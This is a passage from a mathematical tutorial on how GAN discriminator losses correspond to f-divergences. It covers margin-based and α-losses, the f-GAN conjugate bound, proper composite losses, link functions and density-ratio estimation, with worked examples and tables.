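The average losses in the last column are on different scales, so we compare each with the loss B of a blind guess. The best discriminator removes 30% of the blind loss under the 0–1 and hinge losses, 9.9% under the squared error, 7.3% under the log loss and 5.1% under the exponential loss. This share is D_g/(2B).

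Rescaling a loss rescales the divergence. If the discriminator outputs a probability t = (1 + v)/2 and its loss is (1 − t)² or t², every squared error is a quarter as large, and D_g is Δ/4. Reid and Williamson derive (1 − u)/(4u + 4) for this version. Multiplying by 8 and adding u − 1 gives (u − 1)²/(u + 1). The least-squares GAN also trains its discriminator on a squared error, but it gives the generator a separate loss.

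Some published versions of these results contain errors. Balsubramani's table and the *KGAN* paper both reverse the sign of the best discriminator for the 0–1 loss, so it would label real samples as generated. *KGAN* also reverses the sign for the hinge loss. Balsubramani's f for the squared error is too small by a factor of 4.

### Which discriminators reveal the density ratio

The best score v determines the ratio u under each of three losses: u is e^v for the log loss, e^(2v) for the exponential loss and (1 + v)/(1 − v) for the squared-error loss. Applying the log-loss formula to a discriminator trained with the exponential loss would give a ratio of 1.26 at A instead of 1.6.

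The 0–1 loss shares the hinge's limitation that the best score shows only which density is larger. Suppose the generator improves until it produces A 79% of the time, compared with 80% in the data. The best log-loss scores shrink from 0.470 and −0.916 to 0.013 and −0.049, while the best hinge scores stay at 1 and −1. With the hinge, the improvement appears only in the average loss, which rises from 0.70 to 0.99 as the total variation falls from 0.30 to 0.01.

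The difference comes from the shape of f, which is a maximum of lines, one for each discriminator output. For the hinge loss, two lines are enough, and they meet at u = 1, so the best output takes only two values. A curved f touches a different line at each u, so the best output changes with the ratio.

A piecewise-linear f has another weakness when the two classes are not equally common. For a share π of real samples, the rule becomes

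f(u) = −min_t [πu l1(t) + (1 − π) l0(t)].

With four real samples for every generated one, the 0–1 loss gives f(u) = −min(0.8u, 0.2), which has its kink at u = 0.25. Both ratios in the running example are above 0.25, so the best discriminator labels everything as real and is wrong 20% of the time. A blind guess is wrong equally often, so the divergence is zero even though p and q differ. The log loss still gives a positive divergence, the 0.0341 found earlier, because its f is curved everywhere.

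### Losses that treat the two classes differently

All the divergences in the table are symmetric in p and q because the losses use φ(v) for one class and φ(−v) for the other. Swapping p and q therefore has the same effect as changing the sign of every score, which leaves the lowest average loss unchanged. The two KL divergences are asymmetric, so no margin-based loss can produce them. The general formula also covers asymmetric losses.

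The dual discriminator GAN (D2GAN) provides an example. In its simplest form, with both weights equal to 1, the first discriminator outputs a positive number t and pays −log t on a real sample and t on a generated one. The cost −u log t + t is lowest at t = u, which gives

f(u) = u log u − u.

This is the function for KL(p ‖ q) apart from a linear term. The bound for non-negative losses does not apply, because −log t is negative for t > 1. A second discriminator uses the same losses with the classes swapped and contributes KL(q ‖ p). In the running example, the first discriminator outputs 1.6 at A and 0.4 at B, and the generator's total divergence is 0.193 + 0.223 = 0.416.

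*Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* replaces these losses with arbitrary functions and shows that the generator then minimises a weighted sum of an f-divergence and its reverse. The paper also reviews the single-discriminator rule, but writes it in terms of l1 alone, which is valid only for symmetric losses, where l0(t) = l1(1 − t).

### The α-loss family

Kurri, Sypherd and Sankar (2021), in *Realizing GANs via a Tunable Loss Function*, built a GAN on the α-loss, a family of losses with one adjustable parameter α > 0. The penalty depends on the probability t that the discriminator gives to the correct label:

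ℓ_α(t) = α/(α − 1) × (1 − t^((α − 1)/α)).

The loss is thus l1(t) = ℓ_α(t) on a real sample and l0(t) = ℓ_α(1 − t) on a generated one. As α approaches 1, ℓ_α(t) approaches the log loss, −log t. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the absolute error, 1 − t. At α = ½, it is 1/t − 1. With the sigmoid t = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), this equals e^(−v), the exponential loss.

To find the best discriminator, note that the derivative of ℓ_α(t) is −t^(−1/α). Setting the derivative of uℓ_α(t) + ℓ_α(1 − t) to zero gives t/(1 − t) = u^α. Each penalty is convex in t, so this is the minimum, and

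D*(x) = p(x)^α / (p(x)^α + q(x)^α).

Substituting it into the rule gives

f(u) = α/(α − 1) × [(1 + u^α)^(1/α) − (1 + u)].

After subtracting f(1), the divergence is

D_α(p, q) = α/(α − 1) × [∫ (p^α + q^α)^(1/α) dx − 2^(1/α)].

Österreicher proposed this divergence in 1996. Liese and Vajda later called it the Arimoto divergence, after Arimoto, who first studied the α-loss in 1971. It is the squared Hellinger distance at α = ½, twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the limit α → 1, and total variation as α → ∞. At α = ½, the integrand is p + q + 2√(pq) and the factor in front is −1, so D_α = 2 − 2∫√(pq), which is H².

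In the limit α → ∞, the discriminator's objective is E_p[D] − E_q[D] − 1. The Wasserstein GAN uses the same difference of averages but measures a different distance, because its discriminator can output any real number and must not change too quickly from point to point.

The table shows how α affects the running example. The last column gives the share of the blind loss that the best discriminator removes.

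| α | Penalty ℓ_α(t) | D*(A) | D*(B) | D_α(p, q) | Share of blind loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ¼(t^(−4) − 1) | 0.523 | 0.454 | 0.329 | 4.4% |
| ½ | 1/t − 1 | 0.558 | 0.387 | 0.103 | 5.1% |
| 1 | −log t | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.101 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 1.5(1 − t^(2/3)) | 0.804 | 0.060 | 0.166 | 15.0% |
| ∞ | 1 − t | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 30.0% |

As α increases, the divergence first falls and then rises, partly because its scale changes. Its largest possible value is 7.5 at α = 0.2 but 1 in the total variation limit.

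Kurri and colleagues showed that if one Arimoto divergence goes to zero along a sequence of generators, all the others do too. Their proof uses bounds by Österreicher and Vajda that place every D_α between two functions of the total variation, both of which go to zero when it does. In the running example, where the total variation is 0.3, the bounds place D_1 between 0.091 and 0.416. The result assumes ample data and an unrestricted discriminator, and it does not cover how fast training converges.

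The choice of α also sets the discriminator's confidence. The optimal raw score, before the sigmoid, is α log u, so α multiplies the log-ratio. Outputs are all near ½ when α is small and move towards 0 and 1 as it increases. In the limit of infinite α, the discriminator assigns each point entirely to the class with the larger density. Only α = 1 gives the true class probability. For any other finite α, the density ratio can still be recovered as u = [D*/(1 − D*)]^(1/α), but omitting the exponent 1/α when α = 3 would give a ratio of 4.1 at A.

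*Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* rejects using one α for real samples and another for generated ones because the best discriminator would no longer output ½ when p = q. That requirement seems too strict. With α = 1 on real samples and α = ½ on generated ones, the best discriminator outputs 0.382 when p = q, but this pair of losses still gives an f-divergence that is zero only when the distributions match.

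Changing α affects the discriminator's confidence much more when the distributions barely overlap. Welfert and colleagues give an example in which the data are centred at −2 and the generated samples at 2, both normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The log-ratio at x is −16x, so at the centre of the generated samples (x = 2) the optimal discriminator outputs about 10^(−14) for α = 1 and 0.0017 for α = 0.2.

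## How do you find a loss for a chosen divergence?

Suppose we want a GAN to minimise a particular f-divergence. Let the discriminator output an estimate w(x) of the density ratio, and charge it

l1(w) = −f′(w) on a real sample and l0(w) = w f′(w) − f(w) on a generated one,

where f′ is the derivative of f. The best discriminator then outputs the true ratio u = p/q, and the highest value of V is exactly D_f(p, q). This works for any differentiable convex f, including the functions for the two KL divergences, which no margin-based loss can produce.

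These partial losses are one way of writing the f-GAN objective of Nowozin and colleagues. They built it on a method for estimating divergences from samples, from *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008).

### A lower bound from the convex conjugate

Every loss gives an f that is a maximum of straight lines, one for each discriminator output. To go backwards, we need to write a given f as a maximum of lines. The convex conjugate of f does this. For a slope t, it is

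f*(t) = max_u [ut − f(u)],

the smallest amount by which we must lower the line ut so that it never rises above f. (Where there is no largest value, read "max" as the least upper bound.) The line ut − f*(t) is therefore the highest line of slope t that stays on or below the curve. If f is convex and lower semicontinuous, a mild condition on its behaviour at the ends of its range, these lines together give back f:

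f(u) = max_t [ut − f*(t)].

Now let the discriminator choose a slope T(x) at each point. Whatever it chooses, uT − f*(T) is at most f(u). Averaging over the generator's distribution, and using qu = p, gives

D_f(p, q) ≥ E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))].

The right-hand side contains only averages over samples, so we can estimate it without knowing either density. Nguyen and colleagues maximised it to estimate the KL divergence and the density ratio between two fixed distributions. In an f-GAN, the discriminator maximises the same quantity while the generator minimises it. The partial losses are l1 = −T and l0 = f*(T).

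The bound is tight when the chosen line touches the curve at the true ratio, so the optimal function is

T*(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)).

Nguyen and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers restricted discriminators and functions f with kinks. (They apply f to q/p, so their formulas need converting.) Equality holds if and only if the discriminator's class contains a function whose value at every x is in the subdifferential of f at the ratio. The subdifferential is the set of slopes of lines that touch the curve there without crossing it. For a smooth f it contains only f′(u), but for total variation, with f(u) = ½∣u − 1∣, it contains every slope from −½ to ½ at u = 1. The "only if" is slightly too strong, because a class without such a function may still come arbitrarily close to the divergence, as bounded functions can when the optimal T is unbounded.

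Nowozin and colleagues say their expression is only a lower bound because they swap the maximum with the integral and because the class of discriminators may be too small. Only the second reason matters here. The swap loses nothing, because an unrestricted discriminator can pick the best output at each point separately, as in the original game.

### The same bound from tangent lines

Shannon derives the bound without conjugates. A smooth convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents. The tangent at w, evaluated at u, gives

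f(u) ≥ f(w) + (u − w) f′(w) = u f′(w) − [w f′(w) − f(w)],

and averaging over q gives

D_f(p, q) ≥ E_p[f′(w)] − E_q[w f′(w) − f(w)].

This is V with the partial losses from the start of the section. If f is strictly convex, a tangent touches the curve at only one point, so equality requires w = u wherever q is positive. The two derivations agree because T = f′(w) is the slope of the tangent and f*(f′(w)) = w f′(w) − f(w).

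The tangents also show how far the objective falls below the divergence when the discriminator is wrong. For KL(p ‖ q), f(u) = u log u. The discriminator from the running example outputs 0.6 at A and 0.3 at B, which imply ratios of 1.5 and 0.429, but the true ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. At the true ratio for A, the curve has height 0.7520 and the tangent 0.7487. For B, the heights are −0.3665 and −0.3675. The average gap is 0.0021, so the objective is 0.1906, while the divergence is 0.1927.

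### Losses for KL and reverse KL

For KL(p ‖ q), f′(u) = log u + 1, so

l1(w) = −log w − 1 and l0(w) = w.

The discriminator maximises E_p[log w] + 1 − E_q[w]. At the optimum, w = p/q, so E_q[w] = 1 and the objective equals E_p[log(p/q)]. The first discriminator in D2GAN has the same objective, without the constant 1.

For KL(q ‖ p), f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u, so

l1(w) = 1/w and l0(w) = log w − 1.

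The objective is now 1 − E_p[1/w] − E_q[log w]. At the optimum, E_p[1/w] = E_p[q/p] = 1, which leaves E_q[log(q/p)].

The two pairs are easier to compare in terms of the score v = log w. Shannon also adds a multiple of u − 1 to each f so that f′(1) = 0, which does not change the divergence. The losses become:

| Divergence | Loss on a real sample | Loss on a generated sample |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | −v | e^v − 1 |
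| KL(q ‖ p) | e^(−v) − 1 | v |

Exchanging the two columns and changing the sign of v turns either row into the other. A margin-based loss would be unchanged by this operation, so neither row is margin-based. In the KL(p ‖ q) row, the loss on a real sample falls without limit as the score rises, while the loss on a generated sample never falls below −1. This matches KL(p ‖ q), which can become infinite when the generator misses some of the data, but not when it only puts extra mass elsewhere. A margin-based loss would treat both mismatches alike.

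The sum of the two rows is a mirror-image loss:

φ(v) = e^(−v) − v − 1,

with φ(v) on real samples and φ(−v) on generated ones. Nguyen and colleagues give this loss for the symmetrised divergence KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*. D2GAN uses two discriminators for this sum, but in theory one is enough.

### Output activations and the decision threshold

Not every raw score v is a possible slope of f. The curve −log u, for example, has only negative slopes, and its conjugate −1 − log(−t) is finite only for t < 0. Nowozin and colleagues therefore pass the score through an output activation g_f, so that T = g_f(v) always lies in the permitted range. The f-GAN objective is then

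E_p[g_f(v(x))] − E_q[f*(g_f(v(x)))].

f-GAN describes the choice of activation g_f as somewhat arbitrary, but every g_f is meant to be increasing, so that a high score means "probably data". The reverse KL activation in the supplement, −e^v, is decreasing, so the correct version is the one in the main text, −e^(−v).

The table lists their activations for six functions and adds the best outputs in the running example.

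| Divergence | f(u) | Permitted T | g_f(v) | f*(T) | f′(1) | T* at A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | u log u | any | v | e^(T − 1) | 1 | 1.470, 0.084 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | −log u | T < 0 | −e^(−v) | −1 − log(−T) | −1 | −0.625, −2.500 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (u − 1)² | any | v | T²/4 + T | 0 | 1.200, −1.200 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | T < 1 | 1 − e^(−v) | T/(1 − T) | 0 | 0.209, −0.581 |
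| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | −½ to ½ | ½ tanh v | T | 0 | 0.500, −0.500 |
| Original GAN, 2 JS − log 4 | u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) | T < 0 | −log(1 + e^(−v)) | −log(1 − e^T) | −log 2 | −0.486, −1.253 |

f′(1) is a classification threshold. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so an optimal T above f′(1) means the sample is more likely under the data, and one below it means the sample is more likely under the generator. Total variation has no derivative at 1, so its threshold is zero, the midpoint of the possible slopes there. With KL(p ‖ q), T* is positive at both A and B, so a cut-off at 0 would label both as real. The correct cut-off of 1 assigns A to the data and B to the generator. Nowozin and colleagues recommend this threshold for monitoring how many real and generated samples the discriminator classifies correctly during training. Adding c(u − 1) to f moves the threshold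 by c, and Shannon's normalisation uses this shift to put the threshold at zero for every divergence.

The last row is the original GAN. Its activation is the logarithm of the sigmoid, so if D is the sigmoid of v, then T = log D and f*(T) = −log(1 − D). The objective becomes

E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))],

which is V(D, G). The threshold T = −log 2 corresponds to D = ½.

Other rows also give familiar losses. For the squared Hellinger distance, l1 = e^(−v) − 1 and l0 = e^v − 1, which is the exponential loss minus 1. For total variation, the loss is the absolute error minus ½, where the probability is t = (1 + tanh v)/2.

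In the Pearson row, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), so the activation T = v implies a ratio estimate of w = 1 + v/2, which is negative when the score v is below −2. The loss on a generated sample is w² − 1, so it rises again as v falls below −2. A discriminator can therefore have a higher loss when it is very sure that a generated sample is generated than when it is moderately sure.

Shannon avoids this by using the activation f′(e^v) for every divergence, so the implied ratio e^v is always positive and the best score is always log u. He writes that the activations of Nowozin and colleagues match his up to additive constants for all the divergences he considers, but this is not true of Pearson, where his formula gives 2(e^v − 1) and theirs is v.

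The choices of f and activation are separate, and Novello and Tonello (2024) call them two degrees of freedom in *f-Divergence Based Classification*. The paper applies the same lower bound to ordinary classification, where the ratio to estimate is the probability of a class given an observation. For reverse KL, it sets T = −D, so the best D is the reciprocal of that probability. In a GAN, the same choice would make the best D equal to q/p.

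### Which divergences come from a margin-based loss

The f-GAN construction always gives a pair of partial losses, but a margin-based loss has to produce both from a single function φ. Theorem 1(b) in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences* gives conditions under which this is possible. Nguyen and colleagues define

Ψ(β) = f*(−β).

If the discriminator's output would have a loss of β on a real sample, then T = −β, and the same output would have a loss of Ψ(β) on a generated sample. The graph of Ψ therefore shows the lowest loss achievable on a generated sample for each loss on a real one.

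Let β₁ be the lower end of the range where Ψ is finite, and β₂ the point at which Ψ first reaches its minimum (infinity if it never does). Suppose f is convex and lower semicontinuous, and that

- Ψ is decreasing and convex;
- Ψ(Ψ(β)) = β for every β between β₁ and β₂;
- Ψ(β₀) = β₀ for some β₀ between β₁ and β₂.

If Ψ has all three properties, then some decreasing convex φ satisfies f(u) = −min_v [uφ(v) + φ(−v)]. Conversely, by Theorem 1(a), every decreasing, convex and continuous φ with a negative derivative at 0 leads to a Ψ with these properties.

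The condition Ψ(Ψ(β)) = β means that swapping the two loss values leaves the trade-off curve unchanged. The two values are equal at β₀, which becomes φ(0). The exponential loss meets the condition because Ψ(β) = 1/β is its own inverse, and it has β₀ = 1. KL(p ‖ q) gives Ψ(β) = e^(−β − 1), which fails the condition because Ψ(0) ≈ 0.368 but Ψ(0.368) ≈ 0.255 rather than 0.

Corollary 3 of the same paper is easier to check. A continuous convex f comes from a margin-based loss if and only if f(u) = u f(1/u) for every u > 0, which makes the divergence symmetric. This test depends on the linear term in f, so max(0, 1 − u) fails and ½∣u − 1∣ passes, although both describe total variation. The difference does not matter when there are equal numbers of real and generated samples, because the average of f(u) and u f(1/u) always passes and, if the divergence is symmetric, describes the same divergence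 as f.

One divergence comes from infinitely many margin-based losses. To construct one, choose an increasing, continuous and convex function g on the numbers from β₀ upwards, with g(β₀) = β₀ and a positive slope there. Then set φ(0) = β₀ and

φ(v) = g(β₀ − v) for v < 0, and φ(v) = Ψ(g(β₀ + v)) for v > 0.

Every decreasing convex loss that produces f and meets the conditions of Theorem 1(a) has this form. Some choices of g make φ non-convex, but the divergence stays the same.

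For the squared Hellinger distance, g(β) = e^(β − 1) gives the exponential loss. The simpler choice g(β) = β gives

φ(v) = 1 − v for v ≤ 0, and φ(v) = 1/(1 + v) for v > 0.

At A in the running example, the best score is 0.235 with the exponential loss and 0.265 with the new one. At its best score, each loss is 0.791 on a real sample and 1.265 on a generated one. The new loss only assigns a different score to the same pair of loss values.

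### From scores to probabilities

Welfert and colleagues extend the result to discriminators that output a probability t. Assuming ample data and a sufficiently flexible discriminator, they prove in Theorem 1 that a GAN with a symmetric loss (l0(t) = l1(1 − t)) minimises an f-divergence. They also prove the converse under the same assumptions: for every symmetric f-divergence, there is a symmetric loss whose GAN minimises it. The first half of the theorem is a special case of the general formula for f.

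To prove the converse, they take a margin-based loss from the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues and convert its score into a probability with an invertible link. For the symmetrised KL divergence, the sigmoid gives

l1(t) = (1 − t)/t − log(t/(1 − t)) − 1.

Their Theorem 5 compares the discriminator's problem in this GAN with its problem in an f-GAN for the same symmetric divergence. It calls two problems equivalent if an invertible map between the discriminator outputs leaves the value of the objective unchanged. The theorem requires that

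- some strictly convex and differentiable l1 satisfies f(u) = max_t [−u l1(t) − l1(1 − t)], with t between 0 and 1;
- the expression in brackets has a local maximum in t for every u;
- the map from the ratio u to the best output t is a bijection.

The change of variable is T = −l1(D), which for the log loss is T = log D.

The following argument shows why such conditions are useful. For any loss, f lies on or above the line −u l1(t) − l0(t), so f*(−l1(t)) ≤ l0(t). Replacing D with T = −l1(D) therefore never lowers the objective, and it leaves the objective unchanged if each output is the best one for some density ratio. With squared error on unrestricted scores, the objective can change. A score of 2 has a loss of 1 on a real sample and 9 on a generated one, while a score of 0 has a loss of 1 on either. No density ratio makes 2 the best score, and the replacement lowers the loss on a generated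 sample from 9 to f*(−1) = 1.

The α-losses meet the conditions for every finite α. The absolute error, the limit as α goes to infinity, does not, because it is linear and the discriminator's best output is 0 or 1 whenever u ≠ 1. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Welfert and colleagues include infinite α in their Corollary 1, and in that case the substitution T = D − 1 still turns one objective into the other.

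Equivalent objectives can lead to different training. If the f-GAN's activation is −l1(sigmoid(v)), the discriminator takes the same gradient steps in both versions. With a different activation, the steps generally differ, even though the maximum is the same.

### Is the correspondence one-to-one?

Welfert and colleagues refer to their result as a "one-to-one correspondence". Each loss does give exactly one divergence, but a symmetric divergence can come from several symmetric losses, even when the discriminator outputs a probability. For example, take

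l1(t) = (1 − t)/t or l1(t) = √((1 − t)/t),

with l0(t) = l1(1 − t) in both cases. Each gives f(u) = −2√u, and therefore the squared Hellinger distance. The version without the square root is the α-loss at α = ½. Only the version with the square root has the true class probabilities as its best outputs. Theorem 1 of Welfert and colleagues thus proves that a matching loss exists, but not that there is only one.

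Reid and Williamson obtain a correspondence that really is one-to-one by fixing the share of real samples and comparing f-divergences with reductions in Bayes risk instead of with arbitrary losses. Let L(η) be the lowest expected loss at a point where a fraction η of the samples are real. For equal numbers of real and generated samples, their Theorem 9 matches f with

L(η) = −2(1 − η) f(η/(1 − η)).

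This function is concave, and their Theorem 7 turns any concave L into a proper loss:

l1(t) = L(t) + (1 − t)L′(t) and l0(t) = L(t) − tL′(t).

Nothing here requires symmetry. For KL(p ‖ q), L(η) = −2η log(η/(1 − η)), and the proper loss is

l1(t) = −2 log(t/(1 − t)) − 2 and l0(t) = 2t/(1 − t).

With w = t/(1 − t), these are twice the f-GAN losses for KL(p ‖ q), because each class has weight ½ in the average loss. For f(u) = −2√u, the same formulas give twice the square-root loss above, so requiring a proper loss rules out the α-loss at α = ½.

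For a smooth f, the proper loss is unique up to adding a constant to each partial loss, which corresponds to adding a linear term to f. Where f has a kink, L has one too, so the slope L′ is not uniquely determined there. For total variation, the kink in L is at t = ½, so the loss at that point is not uniquely determined.

Reid and Williamson reconcile their result with the many losses of Nguyen and colleagues by noting that a proper loss gives different margin-based losses when combined with different link functions. The exponential loss and the alternative with φ(v) = 1/(1 + v) are both the square-root loss with different links. This explanation does not cover the hinge loss, because its best score takes only two values when u ≠ 1 and so cannot encode a probability.

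The proper loss also depends on the share of real samples. If there are four real samples for every generated one and the discriminator outputs the true class probability t, the density ratio is w = t/(4(1 − t)). For the divergence to remain KL(p ‖ q), the loss must be −(log w + 1)/0.8 on real samples and w/0.2 on generated ones.

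## What does the loss decide besides the divergence?

The divergence applies only when the discriminator is optimal, and a real discriminator never quite is. The loss also determines the penalty for each error in the estimated density ratio, and the link function determines how strongly training corrects that error. Two losses with the same divergence can therefore train the discriminator differently.

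### The cost of a wrong density ratio

Suppose the discriminator's output at x implies a density ratio w(x), while the true ratio is u(x). By the tangent bound, its objective is the average height at u of the tangents to f at w:

V = E_q[f(w) + (u − w) f′(w)].

The divergence is E_q[f(u)], so the gap between the two is

D_f(p, q) − V = E_q[B_f(u, w)], where B_f(u, w) = f(u) − f(w) − (u − w) f′(w).

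The Bregman divergence B_f between two numbers u and w is the vertical distance, at u, between the curve f and its tangent at w. With the generator fixed, raising V therefore lowers the average Bregman divergence between the true ratio and the estimate. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the discriminator's average loss exceeds the Bayes risk by half the gap.

Taylor's theorem gives another form of the same quantity:

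B_f(u, w) = ∫ |u − s| f″(s) ds, with s running over the interval between w and u.

A small error w − u in the density ratio adds about ½ f″(u)(w − u)² to the loss, so errors count more at ratios u where the second derivative f″ is large.

The table applies this to three wrong estimates. It uses Shannon's scaling, f″(1) = 1, so that all the objectives penalise small errors near u = 1 equally. The penalties are per unit of generator mass.

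| Objective | f″(u) | B_f(u, w) | u = 0.1, w = 0.2 | u = 10, w = 10.1 | u = 10, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8/(1 + u)³ | 4(w − u)²/[(1 + w)²(1 + u)] | 0.025 | 0.00003 | 0.082 |
| Log loss | 2/[u(1 + u)] | 2u log(u/w) − 2(u + 1) log((u + 1)/(w + 1)) | 0.053 | 0.00009 | 0.363 |
| Exponential loss | u^(−3/2) | 2(√u − √w)²/√w | 0.077 | 0.00016 | 0.767 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1/u | u log(u/w) − u + w | 0.031 | 0.00050 | 3.069 |
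| Pearson chi-squared | 1 | ½(w − u)² | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 |

Under the squared error, overestimating u by 0.1 raises the loss about 860 times as much at u = 0.1 as at u = 10. The factor is 590 for the log loss, 490 for the exponential loss and 62 for KL. Only the Pearson objective penalises the two errors equally.

The squared error gives little weight to errors in large ratios because it measures errors in the class probability. Ratios of 10 and 20 correspond to probabilities of 0.909 and 0.952, which are only 0.043 apart. Ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to 0.091 and 0.167, which are 0.076 apart even though the ratios are much closer.

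By contrast, a relative error such as doubling the ratio is penalised more at u = 10 than at u = 0.1 under every objective in the table, by a factor of 3.3 for the squared error and 100 for KL. But a region where u = 10 holds ten times as much data mass as generator mass. Whatever the true ratio, the penalty for doubling it is 0.307 per unit of data mass under KL(p ‖ q) and 0.193 per unit of generator mass under the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p).

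### Two routes to the density ratio

As a discriminator trains, it estimates a density ratio, which is a statistical problem with its own literature. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list four approaches to comparing two densities from samples: class-probability estimation, divergence minimisation, ratio matching and moment matching. The original GAN uses class-probability estimation, in which an output t implies the ratio w = t/(1 − t).

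Ratio matching fits a model w(x) to the ratio directly, by minimising E_q[B_f(u, w)]. The true ratio is unknown, but the only term that involves u and not w is E_q[f(u)], which is constant during the fit. What remains is

E_q[w f′(w) − f(w)] − E_p[f′(w)],

and both averages can be estimated from samples. This is exactly −V, so the discriminator step of an f-GAN is ratio matching, as Uehara and colleagues pointed out.

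Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, connected the two routes in general. Two popular ratio-matching methods are KL importance estimation, which minimises E_q[w] − E_p[log w], and least-squares importance fitting, which minimises ½E_q[w²] − E_p[w]. Both use class-probability losses, written in terms of w instead of t. Conversely, they showed that minimising essentially any class-probability loss also minimises a Bregman divergence to the true ratio. In principle, the network can therefore learn the same things by either route, but the routes differ in what it outputs and in which errors they penalise most.

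The choice of output can still matter a lot in practice. Uehara and colleagues built b-GAN, whose discriminator outputs the ratio w itself. Early in training the two distributions barely overlap, so the true ratio is enormous on real samples and tiny on generated ones. They found that b-GAN did not work properly when w could be any positive number, so they used a scaled sigmoid to keep w between 0 and 2.

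On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training with the Pearson objective ran without stopping. With KL(p ‖ q) it stopped between the 20,000th and 37,000th epoch unless the learning rate was small, and with KL(q ‖ p) it stopped even sooner. Estimating p/(0.2p + 0.8q) instead of p/q solved the problem for KL(p ‖ q). This relative ratio cannot exceed 5, so the result fits the explanation that extreme ratios caused training to stop.

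Uehara and colleagues attribute the Pearson objective's stability to its lack of a logarithm. The cap on w may also have contributed, since it prevents the large estimates that this objective would penalise most.

An estimated ratio is also useful after a generative model has been trained. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (Husain, De Bortoli and Nock, 2026) trains a discriminator against a finished model and multiplies the model's density q by the estimated ratio, w = (f′)⁻¹(T). If w is exact, qw equals the data density p. The paper applies this to diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, using the gradient of the log density. The correction adds the gradient of log w to that gradient, so it is unaffected if w is wrong by a constant factor, but an error that varies from point to point would change it.

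### The same divergence with a different link

The link function determines which score v the network must produce to express a given ratio. Nock, Cranko and colleagues show in *f-GANs in an Information Geometric Nutshell* that any invertible link can be combined with any differentiable f without changing the divergence. If t(v) is the probability for a score v, they put w(v) = t(v)/(1 − t(v)) into the f-GAN losses.

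A loss built this way is a proper composite loss, meaning that the score that minimises the expected loss encodes the true class probability. The output activation, which Nowozin and colleagues called somewhat arbitrary, must then be g_f(v) = f′(w(v)), where w(v) is the density ratio implied by the score v. Choosing the activation therefore amounts to choosing the link between class probability and score. Their Pearson activation does not meet this condition because it can imply a negative ratio.

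The effect on training appears in the gradient. Per unit of generator mass, the loss at a point is −u f′(w) + w f′(w) − f(w). Its derivative with respect to the score is

(w − u) f″(w) w′(v).

The divergence determines the first two factors, and the link determines the third. The gradient is zero at the true ratio under every link, but elsewhere its size can vary widely depending on the link.

The next table compares four composite losses for the squared Hellinger distance, with f(u) = −2√u. The true ratio is 0.4, as at point B in the running example. A positive gradient means that gradient descent lowers the score.

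| Ratio implied by v | Loss on a real sample | Loss on a generated sample | Gradient at w = 0.01 | Gradient at w = 1 | Gradient at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(2v) | e^(−v) | e^v | −3.90 | 0.60 | 9.96 |
| (v + √(1 + v²))² | √(1 + v²) − v | √(1 + v²) + v | −0.77 | 0.60 | 1.97 |
| (1 + v)² if v ≥ 0, (1 − v)^(−2) if v < 0 | 1/(1 + v) if v ≥ 0, 1 − v if v < 0 | 1 + v if v ≥ 0, 1/(1 − v) if v < 0 | −0.39 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
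| 1/v², with v < 0 | −v | −1/v | −0.39 | 0.60 | 99.60 |

All four gradients are equal when the discriminator treats the sample as equally likely to be real or generated (w = 1). When it is confidently wrong, with w = 100, the largest gradient is about 100 times the smallest. The gap from the divergence is the same in every row because it depends only on u and w.

With the canonical link described by Reid and Williamson, the gradient of the expected loss at a point is simply t − η, the error in the class probability, and the loss is convex in the score. For the log loss, the canonical link gives the usual sigmoid. For the square-root loss behind the squared Hellinger distance, it gives the second row of the table, apart from a factor of 2 in the score.

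In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) uses "canonical" for a different choice, v = f′(w) (last row). The gradient is then w − u, the error in the ratio itself. The loss is again convex, but a large overestimate now produces a very large gradient.

Convexity in the score guarantees an easy optimisation only if the score is a linear function of the parameters. A neural network's score is not, so the best link for a GAN is an empirical question. Nock and colleagues tried replacing the sigmoid in the original GAN with the Matsushita link,

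t = ½(1 + v/√(1 + v²)),

which implies the ratio in the second row. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it did better than the sigmoid with both of the network designs they tested. The log loss is not convex in this score, so convexity would have favoured the sigmoid. One small dataset cannot settle which link is better in general, but the result suggests that the link is worth tuning separately from the divergence.

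Together, f and the link determine a proper composite loss up to additive constants. Zellinger proves this for a strictly convex, twice differentiable f and an increasing map from scores to ratios.

### Every divergence as a sum of 0–1 problems

The weight f″ can be interpreted in terms of classification. If a discriminator only labels samples as real or generated, and a fraction π of the samples are real, the best rule is to label x as real when u(x) is above (1 − π)/π. This threshold is 1 when π = ½ and 9 when π = 0.1. The thresholds are the same for equal numbers of real and generated samples if the penalty is π for mislabelling a real sample and 1 − π for mislabelling a generated one.

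Let S(π) be the amount by which the lowest possible error rate falls when the discriminator is allowed to observe the sample. Reid and Williamson give the formula

D_f(p, q) = ∫ S(π) γ(π) dπ, with γ(π) = f″((1 − π)/π)/π³,

where π runs from 0 to 1. Every f-divergence is thus a weighted sum of the same 0–1 problems, and γ contains the weights. The result goes back to earlier work by Österreicher and Vajda and by Gutenbrunner.

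In the running example, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. A threshold above 1.6 or below 0.4 gives both points the same label, so observing the sample does not help. S(π) is therefore positive only for π between 0.385 and 0.714. It rises linearly to 0.15 at π = ½ and falls linearly back to zero, forming a triangle of area 0.0247. For the squared error, γ(π) = 8 everywhere, so the divergence is 8 × 0.0247 = 0.198, the triangular discrimination found earlier.

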